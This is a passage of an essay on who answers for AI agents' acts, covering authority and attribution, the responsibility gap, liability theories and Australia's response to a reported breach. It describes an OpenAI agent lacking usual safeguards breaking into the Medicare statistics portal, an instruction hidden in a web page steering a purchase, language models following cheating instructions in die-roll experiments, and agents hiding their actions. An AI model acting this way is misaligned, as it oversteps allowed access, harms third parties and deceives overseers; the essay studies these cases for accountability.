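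The Spec describes what OpenAI hopes its models will do, so it is not evidence that they do it. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the new version with the old one in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found them similar in philosophy and in practice. His main new criticism is that in many of the added examples, several reasons support the same answer, so the examples don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. This matters here because we can't tell from an easy case what governs a model. If the instruction, the user's wishes and ordinary caution all favour keeping the backups, a model that keeps them might be following any of the three.

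The chain of command also means that several people usually instruct an AI agent. Suppose the company that runs the woman's shopping program has told it to favour one manufacturer's shoes. Her instruction explains why the program bought running shoes for under $100, but the company's explains why it bought that brand. As with the spokesperson who chose her own insulting words, a detailed description of the purchase shows that the woman's instruction governed only part of it.

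### Is authority enough?

A simpler view is that none of this matters to attribution. On this view, an AI agent's act belongs to the principal if it falls within the authority she gave, whatever was driving the agent. A merchant can read a signed limit of one pair under $100, and a court can compare an order with it, without asking what a machine intends. The two views usually agree:

| What the AI agent did | Within the authority given? | Did the instruction govern it? |
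|---|---|---|
| Bought one pair of shoes under $100, as asked | Yes | Yes |
| Ordered forty pairs because of a fault | No | No |
| Deleted backups that the owner had told it to keep | No | No |
| Deleted backups that the owner had said it could delete, and would have deleted them anyway | Yes | No |
| Bought a $99 pair because of an instruction hidden in a web page | Apparently | No |

The first case on which they disagree favours authority. The owner had said that the agent could delete the backups, so she can hardly complain that it would have ignored a different instruction. Similarly, a company cannot disown an order that its clerk was authorised to place by proving that the clerk would have placed it even without authority. Someone who thinks the instruction must govern could reply that the owner only *permitted* the deletion and did not do it through the agent. That may be correct,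 but it makes little practical difference to her, because she had agreed to accept the result.

The hidden instruction is a harder case for authority. The woman asked for something decent to run in for under $100, and the shoes cost $99, so the purchase is within her limits. But a stranger chose the shoes. She did not choose them, and neither did her program in any sense that reflected her request. If the stranger owns the shop, it would be absurd to let him insist that she bought the shoes of her own accord because the price was below her limit.

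Defenders of authority can deal with this by describing the authority more carefully. A club that draws lots for its treasurer has agreed to accept the result of a fair draw, so it does not have to accept a rigged one. Likewise, the woman agreed to accept whatever her program found by searching for shoes that suited her request, not a stranger's choice delivered through the program. The hidden instruction therefore took the purchase outside the authority she had given the program, even though the price was within her limit.

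This is a good answer, but it makes the agent's workings relevant again. To decide whether she authorised the purchase, someone has to find out whether her instruction or the stranger's led the program to those shoes. Authority alone is enough only when the principal has specified everything that matters to her in terms others can check, such as an exact model and a maximum price. When she has left the choice to the program, she has also authorised a way of choosing.

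This still does not show that the program must intend anything in the sense that Garcia-Godinez requires of a proxy. A rigged draw is invalid even though lottery balls have no intentions. The woman needs her instruction to guide the search, and it might do so even if the program doesn't want shoes or know that she exists.

An honest merchant who could not have discovered the hidden instruction is in a different position from the stranger. He saw a valid signature and an order within the limits, and he may already have sent the shoes. Under the Model Law, the order would probably count as the woman's, and the exception for unexpected actions would not help her against him. What was governing her program matters in a dispute between her and the stranger, but in a dispute with the merchant it matters more what each of them could have known.

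## Who is accountable when nobody intended the harm?

An act can count as a principal's even if it harmed a stranger and neither the principal nor the doer intended the harm. After a harm, people usually look for someone who intended it or was at least careless. When the doer is an AI agent, there may be no one who intended the harm, and carelessness can be hard to prove.

In June 2026 one of OpenAI's AI agents broke into an Australian government website that nobody had told it to enter. OpenAI built the agent, ran it and chose its task, so the usual argument about which company was in charge doesn't complicate the question of who is accountable.

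### The Medicare portal

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the breach from emails and messages that a minister released to parliament. OpenAI's researchers had asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models, to find out how much Australia spends on medicines. The agent first tried to get non-public data from one health agency and failed. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it broke into the statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. The portal supplies aggregated figures, mostly to researchers, and the government has found no evidence that the agent reached any patient's records.

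Whether the agent intended the break-in depends on what "intended" means. Coker's *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (2026) reports that Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, said the agent tried different techniques to get the information. If it broke in to get the figures, it intended the break-in under Ward and colleagues' definition, which counts the means to a goal as intended. But nothing suggests that it aimed to hurt anyone. OpenAI did not intend even the break-in. Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026) reports that the company told the magazine its models had taken "actions we did not intend".

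Stone (2026) reports in *When AI Agents Break In, Governments Shouldn't Be Stuck With the Cleanup* that OpenAI took 54 days to notice the breach and another 30 to tell the government. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, at an address for security tips from the public. Staff saw the email the next afternoon, but the prime minister's office did not hear about it until nine days after OpenAI sent it. Stone points out that OpenAI had lobbyists in Australia who knew how to reach ministers.

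### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias gave the general problem its name in *The responsibility gap* (2004). His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A person is responsible for what a machine does only if he has enough control over it, which includes being able to predict its behaviour.
2. A machine that learns can come to behave in ways that neither its makers nor its operator could have predicted.
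3. So neither the makers nor the operator have enough control to be responsible for that behaviour.
4. The machine is not responsible either, because it is not the kind of thing that can be.
5. So nobody is responsible.

Matthias thought society would have to either stop using such machines, which he considered unrealistic, or accept that traditional ways of assigning responsibility no longer cover everything the machines do.

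Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagined an autonomous weapon that commits what would be a war crime if a soldier did it. Neither the programmer nor the officer who sent it into battle chose the target, and the programmer may have warned the army that the weapon could be unpredictable. Punishing the weapon would be pointless, because it cannot suffer. Sparrow held that fighting a war justly requires someone to be responsible for the deaths in it, so he concluded that using such weapons would be wrong.

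In the Lowy Institute's *Hostile acts without intent*, Cory Alpert raises a related worry about the Medicare breach. If a Russian organisation had broken into the portal, Australia would have assumed the break-in was deliberate. Alpert argues that a hostile act may now have no human decision behind it, and that a government with only minutes to respond could mistake an accident for an attack.

### How wide is the gap?

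Matthias's first step requires too much foresight. A man who fires a gun into the air in a crowded town cannot predict where the bullet will land, but he is still to blame because he knew, or should have known, the kind of harm he might cause. OpenAI probably could not have predicted that its agent would enter this particular portal, but it could perhaps have predicted that an agent with internet access and few safeguards would sometimes get past a barrier it should have left alone. Dana McKay, a computing researcher at RMIT University in Melbourne, told Information Age that it was disingenuous to call the agent "misaligned", since developers program such models to overcome obstacles.

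The argument also treats the harm as a single act, when several people usually made decisions before and after it. No human chose to break into the portal, but people at OpenAI chose to run the test without the usual safeguards, to let the agent use the internet, and how closely to monitor it. Someone also decided how and when to tell Australia. We can ask whether each of these decisions was reasonable without knowing anything about the agent's mind. The 30-day delay is the easiest to judge, because OpenAI had already discovered the breach and no longer had to predict what the agent would do.

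A third reply separates blame from payment. Legislators could make the users or makers of AI agents pay for damage, as dog owners do, even when they were careful. But people also want to punish a wrongdoer, and when a machine has caused the harm, there may be no one who deserves punishment. The legal philosopher John Danaher calls this a "retribution gap".

These replies do not close all of Matthias's gap. If the people involved took every reasonable precaution and could not have foreseen that kind of harm, nobody is to blame for it. That is also true of many accidents without AI, and we do not usually think that somebody must be to blame for a lightning strike. The gap is more troubling when a company replaces an employee with an AI agent. If the employee had done the harm, the victim could have blamed the employee and sued the company. The company should not escape liability just because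 it now uses a machine.

### Risky agents without intentions

In many areas of law, a person is liable only if he had a certain intention or knew certain facts. In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, the law professors Ayres and Balkin (2024) argue that AI programs have no intentions in the way that humans do, so such rules might leave nobody liable for what the programs do. They propose that the law treat the programs as risky agents acting on people's behalf, and judge the people by *objective standards*. An objective standard compares someone's conduct, whatever he was thinking, with what a reasonable person would have done.

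They propose either ascribing an intention to the program, by presuming that it intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of what it does, or asking whether the people who designed, maintained and used it took reasonable care. Where the law already requires more than reasonable care from a human, such as a trustee managing another person's money, it should require as much from a company that uses a program for the same work. Nobody should get "a reduced duty of care" by using an AI agent instead of a human one.

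Ayres and Balkin use defamation as an example. Suppose someone asks a language model to list a politician's crimes, and it invents several. In American law, a public figure who sues for defamation must show *actual malice*, meaning that whoever made the statement knew it was false or recklessly ignored whether it was true. Ayres and Balkin think it makes no sense to ask this about a language model. They compare the model to a badly designed product, and would ask whether its designers chose their training material carefully, tested the model, filtered out harmful answers and kept it up to date. They reject a comparison with a careless journalist because the model does not research a topic and check its sources.

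The person who typed the request has a mind, so the ordinary rules apply to him if he publishes the list. If he sought damaging material about the politician whether or not it was true, Ayres and Balkin would count that as actual malice. They also think users should know that models invent things and should check such claims before spreading them.

One argument for dropping the test of intention for programs is that the test exists to protect human freedom. In *Counterman v. Colorado*, a case about online threats, the US Supreme Court held that prosecutors must show that the speaker was aware his words could be taken as threats. Otherwise, people might keep quiet for fear of breaking the law by accident. A program has no such fear, so on this argument it does not need the same protection.

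Although a program can't be afraid of being sued, its developer can. A developer who must pay damages for every careless falsehood might make its model refuse to discuss politicians' crimes at all, including real ones. Ayres and Balkin reply to a similar point about listeners by noting that the law does not protect a malicious human speaker just because others would like to hear him. But the law protects speakers who make honest mistakes partly because listeners benefit when people speak freely. Listeners would lose some of that benefit if developers became too cautious, so a court deciding what care is reasonable should consider what listeners lose when a model refuses to answer.

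Their claim that AI programs lack intentions is also weaker than it was in 2024, since AI agents now pursue outcomes over long tasks and sometimes hide what they have done. This hardly affects the proposal, because courts already apply objective standards to human drivers, who certainly have intentions. Courts could likewise ask whether OpenAI supervised its agent properly without deciding whether the agent meant to break in.

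The standard of reasonable care works better than the presumption of intention, because it concerns what OpenAI itself did. Presuming that the agent intended to enter the Medicare portal would attribute an intention only to the agent, which cannot be a defendant. A court would need a further rule to attribute that intention to OpenAI, and it would then be convicting the company of an intentional crime because of a state of mind that neither the company nor, perhaps, anything else had.

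### Treating the program like an employee

Ayres and Balkin also compare AI programs to employees. Under the doctrine of *respondeat superior*, an employer is liable for its employees' wrongs even if the employer was careful. A similar rule for AI agents would not require the agent to be a legal person.

Suppose an accountant uses an AI agent to manage her cloud storage, and to save money it deletes files containing her clients' tax records. Her clients could sue her or the agent's developer, and what they must prove depends on the theory:

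| Theory | What the clients must show | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Careless use | The accountant was careless in choosing, instructing or supervising the agent | The accountant |
| Employer-style liability | A careful human doing the same job would not have deleted the files | The accountant, even if she was careful |
| Defective design | A safer design would have prevented the loss at a reasonable cost | The developer |

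The employer's rule needs changes before it fits a machine. An employer normally pays only if the employee did something wrong, such as being careless, and a program probably cannot be careless. A court would have to ask whether a human who did the same thing would have been careless. If the program has no motives, the court could not use the motive test either, and would have to ask whether the deletion was part of the task the accountant had given the agent, or a risk of that task.

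These results do not require first deciding what kind of thing an AI agent is. The legal scholars Daniel Gervais and John Nay separate status, attribution and governance. Status concerns whether an AI system is a legal person. Attribution concerns whose act its output counts as, which article 7 of the UNCITRAL Model Law settles for contracts without giving the system any status. Governance includes rules that companies must test their agents or keep records of what they do, and such rules can apply even when no harm has occurred. People who disagree about whether AI agents deserve legal personality could therefore still agree on who should pay the accountant's clients.

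For defective design, Ayres and Balkin point to the *risk-utility test* that American courts use for other products, which weighs the risks of a design against the cost of making it safer. If one deletion in 1,000 destroys something a client needs, at an average cost of $5,000, each deletion carries an expected loss of $5. Answering a permission request takes a minute of the accountant's time, worth 50 cents, so the developer should have made the agent ask first if that was possible. But if people approve nine out of ten of the harmful deletions without reading the question, asking prevents only 50 cents of expected loss, which is no more than the accountant's minute is worth. The developer would then need a better safeguard, such as keeping deleted files for a month.

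### The developer or the user?

One objection to employer-style liability is that making the accountant pay may do little to restrain the agent. An employee knows he may lose his job if he deletes clients' records, but an AI agent has no job to lose. The accountant cannot retrain the agent, though she can restrict its access, choose a different product or stop using AI agents. The developer can change how the agent behaves for every customer at once, so the developer is the better defendant when the fault lies in the design.

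But the developer does not know which files matter to the accountant, and did not decide to give the agent access to them. If only developers had to pay, users would have less reason to be careful about the access they give. Ayres and Balkin therefore divide responsibility by role, so a company that trains a model, one that adapts it and one that offers it to the public would each have the duties that go with its role.

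Making developers pay has limits too. The Australian prime minister's department reviewed the Medicare breach, and its *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* warns that even the companies developing advanced AI do not know the full extent of its risks. A penalty gives a company a reason to prevent harmful behaviour, but not the knowledge to do so. It can still give the company a reason to run dangerous tests less often. Liability regardless of fault gives it a stronger reason than a duty of care does, because a company that pays only when it is careless can ignore the harm that remains after reasonable precautions.

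The Medicare case avoids the dispute between developer and user, because OpenAI was both. If its agent was a tool, like Perplexity's shopping assistant, then OpenAI itself entered the Medicare portal. OpenAI was therefore an obvious candidate to hold accountable, and the only difficulty was that it had not meant to enter.

Services Australia was also in a worse position than most victims of a badly chosen product. Stone says that people who use AI agents can decide how far to trust them, while an organisation whose website an agent visits may have no choice. He asked officials how much staff time and outside help the investigation had taken, and nobody could tell him. He adds that AI companies hold almost all the evidence about what their agents did. This is a practical argument for employer-style liability. Under a duty of care, Services Australia would have to use OpenAI's own records to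 prove that OpenAI was careless, but under the employer's rule it would need to prove only what the agent had done.

### Arranging not to intend it

People can also evade rules that depend on intention by arranging not to have the intention. A sales manager who would never order his staff to lie can set a target they can reach only by lying, then avoid asking how they reached it.

Economists studied this with human delegates before AI agents were common. In *Self-Interest through Delegation* (2010), John Hamman, George Loewenstein and Roberto Weber had some participants divide money between themselves and a stranger, while others chose someone to divide it for them. The strangers received less when a delegate divided the money. The people who benefited had not made a selfish choice themselves, but they could pick delegates who would.

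Delegating can also protect people from blame. In *Shifting the Blame* (2012), Björn Bartling and Urs Fischbacher let participants choose between a fair and an unfair division or leave the choice to someone else. The people who lost out could then punish the others. When a delegate chose the unfair division, they punished mainly the delegate, not the person who had handed over the choice.

Nils Köbis and colleagues tested delegation to machines in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, which *Nature* published in 2025. Participants reported the results of die rolls and earned more for higher numbers, so they could make money by lying. Some had a program report for them, and the researchers varied how they instructed it:

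- With rules, the participant specified which number the program should report for each roll.
- With examples, the participant chose the data from which the program would learn how to report.
- With a goal, the participant told the program how much weight to give to profit and how much to accuracy.

Participants asked for more cheating when they could instruct the program with examples or a goal than when they had to spell out the false reports. Someone who writes a rule to report a six whenever the die shows a one has plainly decided to lie. Participants could ask for more profit without putting the lie into words, although in this game the program could increase the profit only by misreporting.

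In further experiments, participants gave written instructions to language models or to other people. They did not always ask for more cheating from the machines than from people, but the machines were much more likely to follow instructions to cheat fully. Instructions that forbade cheating reduced it but usually did not eliminate it. The rabbis said a person who sends someone to do wrong can claim he expected the messenger to refuse. A principal has less right to expect refusal from a machine that usually obeys, and the victim loses the protection a reluctant human would have given.

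Die-roll games involve small sums and no identifiable victim, so they cannot show how often a company would behave this way. They also do not show what each participant was thinking, and some who asked for profit may not have connected it with lying. This uncertainty is a reason for an objective standard. A court that had to establish a secret wish to cheat would often fail, and principals who had avoided thinking about the matter would benefit most. If the court instead asks what a reasonable person would have expected from the goal, principals gain no advantage by being vague.

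The philosopher Olle Blomberg argues that someone can also be fully morally blameworthy for what another person freely does without having authorised it. Suppose a landlord who wants a tenant gone tells his violent brother that the tenant has insulted their mother, hoping that the brother will attack the tenant, and he does. The landlord gave no order or permission, but he seems to deserve as much blame as if he had thrown the punch. The brother is fully to blame as well, because blame is not a fixed quantity to be divided between them.

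On Blomberg's view, a man who orders a killing can be fully to blame for it even if, as Garcia-Godinez holds, he does not kill by proxy. The same reasoning applies to a participant who chose "profit" because he wanted the program to lie. It applies less easily to OpenAI, which apparently wanted only some figures about medicines, whereas the landlord hoped for the attack. If OpenAI is to blame, it is for carelessness, and people usually blame the careless less than those who arrange a harm on purpose.

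### Who had to answer for the breach

When Albanese announced the breach on 24 September, he said the government would seek urgent advice on whether anyone had committed an offence and whether to involve the federal police. Blaine Hattie, a lawyer, told Information Age that the relevant kind of offence would be unauthorised access to restricted data, and that AI agents are "a poor fit" for it. An AI agent is not a legal person and cannot have the intention or knowledge that the offence requires. A prosecutor would therefore have to prove that the person or company that deployed the agent had that intention or knowledge, which would be very difficult if the agent did something they had neither directed nor foreseen.

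Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, wanted the government to prosecute OpenAI and hold its officers accountable. He argued that its security was "woeful" and that it could have disconnected the computer from the internet. These are good reasons to think OpenAI was careless, but Hattie's offence does not cover carelessness. Both men could be right, in which case OpenAI deserved punishment for something that was not a crime.

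The *Guardian* reported that OpenAI will not face criminal penalties, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that Albanese did not answer directly when asked whether this was because the company had not technically broken the law.

OpenAI did answer for the breach in other ways. It apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) for both its models' unauthorised access and its handling of the response. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, also apologised to a parliamentary inquiry. The mistakes in the response were OpenAI's own, but in apologising for the access it accepted responsibility for something that none of its staff had decided to do. It could do so without admitting the intention that a prosecutor would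 need to prove.

On 10 November the government accepted 18 recommendations from its review. One is that officials consider a new "failure to prevent" offence. It would apply to a company that develops an AI model that does harm, if the company "fails to take reasonable steps to prevent that harm". This resembles Ayres and Balkin's second method, applied to criminal law. A prosecutor would not have to show that either the company or the model intended the harm. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, said that nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded".

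Albanese did not say directly whether OpenAI would have broken such a law in June. That would depend on what counts as reasonable steps. The missing safeguards and the 54 days OpenAI took to notice the breach would count against it. Stone cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI employees' warnings about poor monitoring of tests went unheeded months before a separate, widely reported incident involving Hugging Face, an AI company. If the employees gave those warnings before June, OpenAI would find it harder to argue that nobody could have foreseen the problem. In its defence, OpenAI could point out that the breach did little damage and that it found the problem through its own review.

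The proposed offence also has gaps. It covers companies that develop models, so it might not cover a business that carelessly runs another company's model. It also concerns preventing the harm, not reporting it, although the delay in reporting was OpenAI's least excusable failure. Another recommendation is that the government consider making companies report AI safety incidents within a fixed time. The government plans to introduce legislation in 2027 and to create a regulator that can impose "significant penalties" on companies that break safety rules, refuse independent checks or fail to report incidents quickly.

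Walsh doubts that fines will work, because the largest AI companies are so rich that it is "almost impossible to fine them enough". He would make their executives criminally liable, which would give them a personal reason to supervise risky tests. It would also make the standard of proof more important, since it is worse to imprison a careful person than to fine a careful company. Executives should be liable only for their own failures, such as ignoring a warning or approving a test without safeguards. Investigators would need the company's internal records to prove such failures, so the reporting rules would have to require companies to keep those records and hand them over, as well as to disclose incidents.
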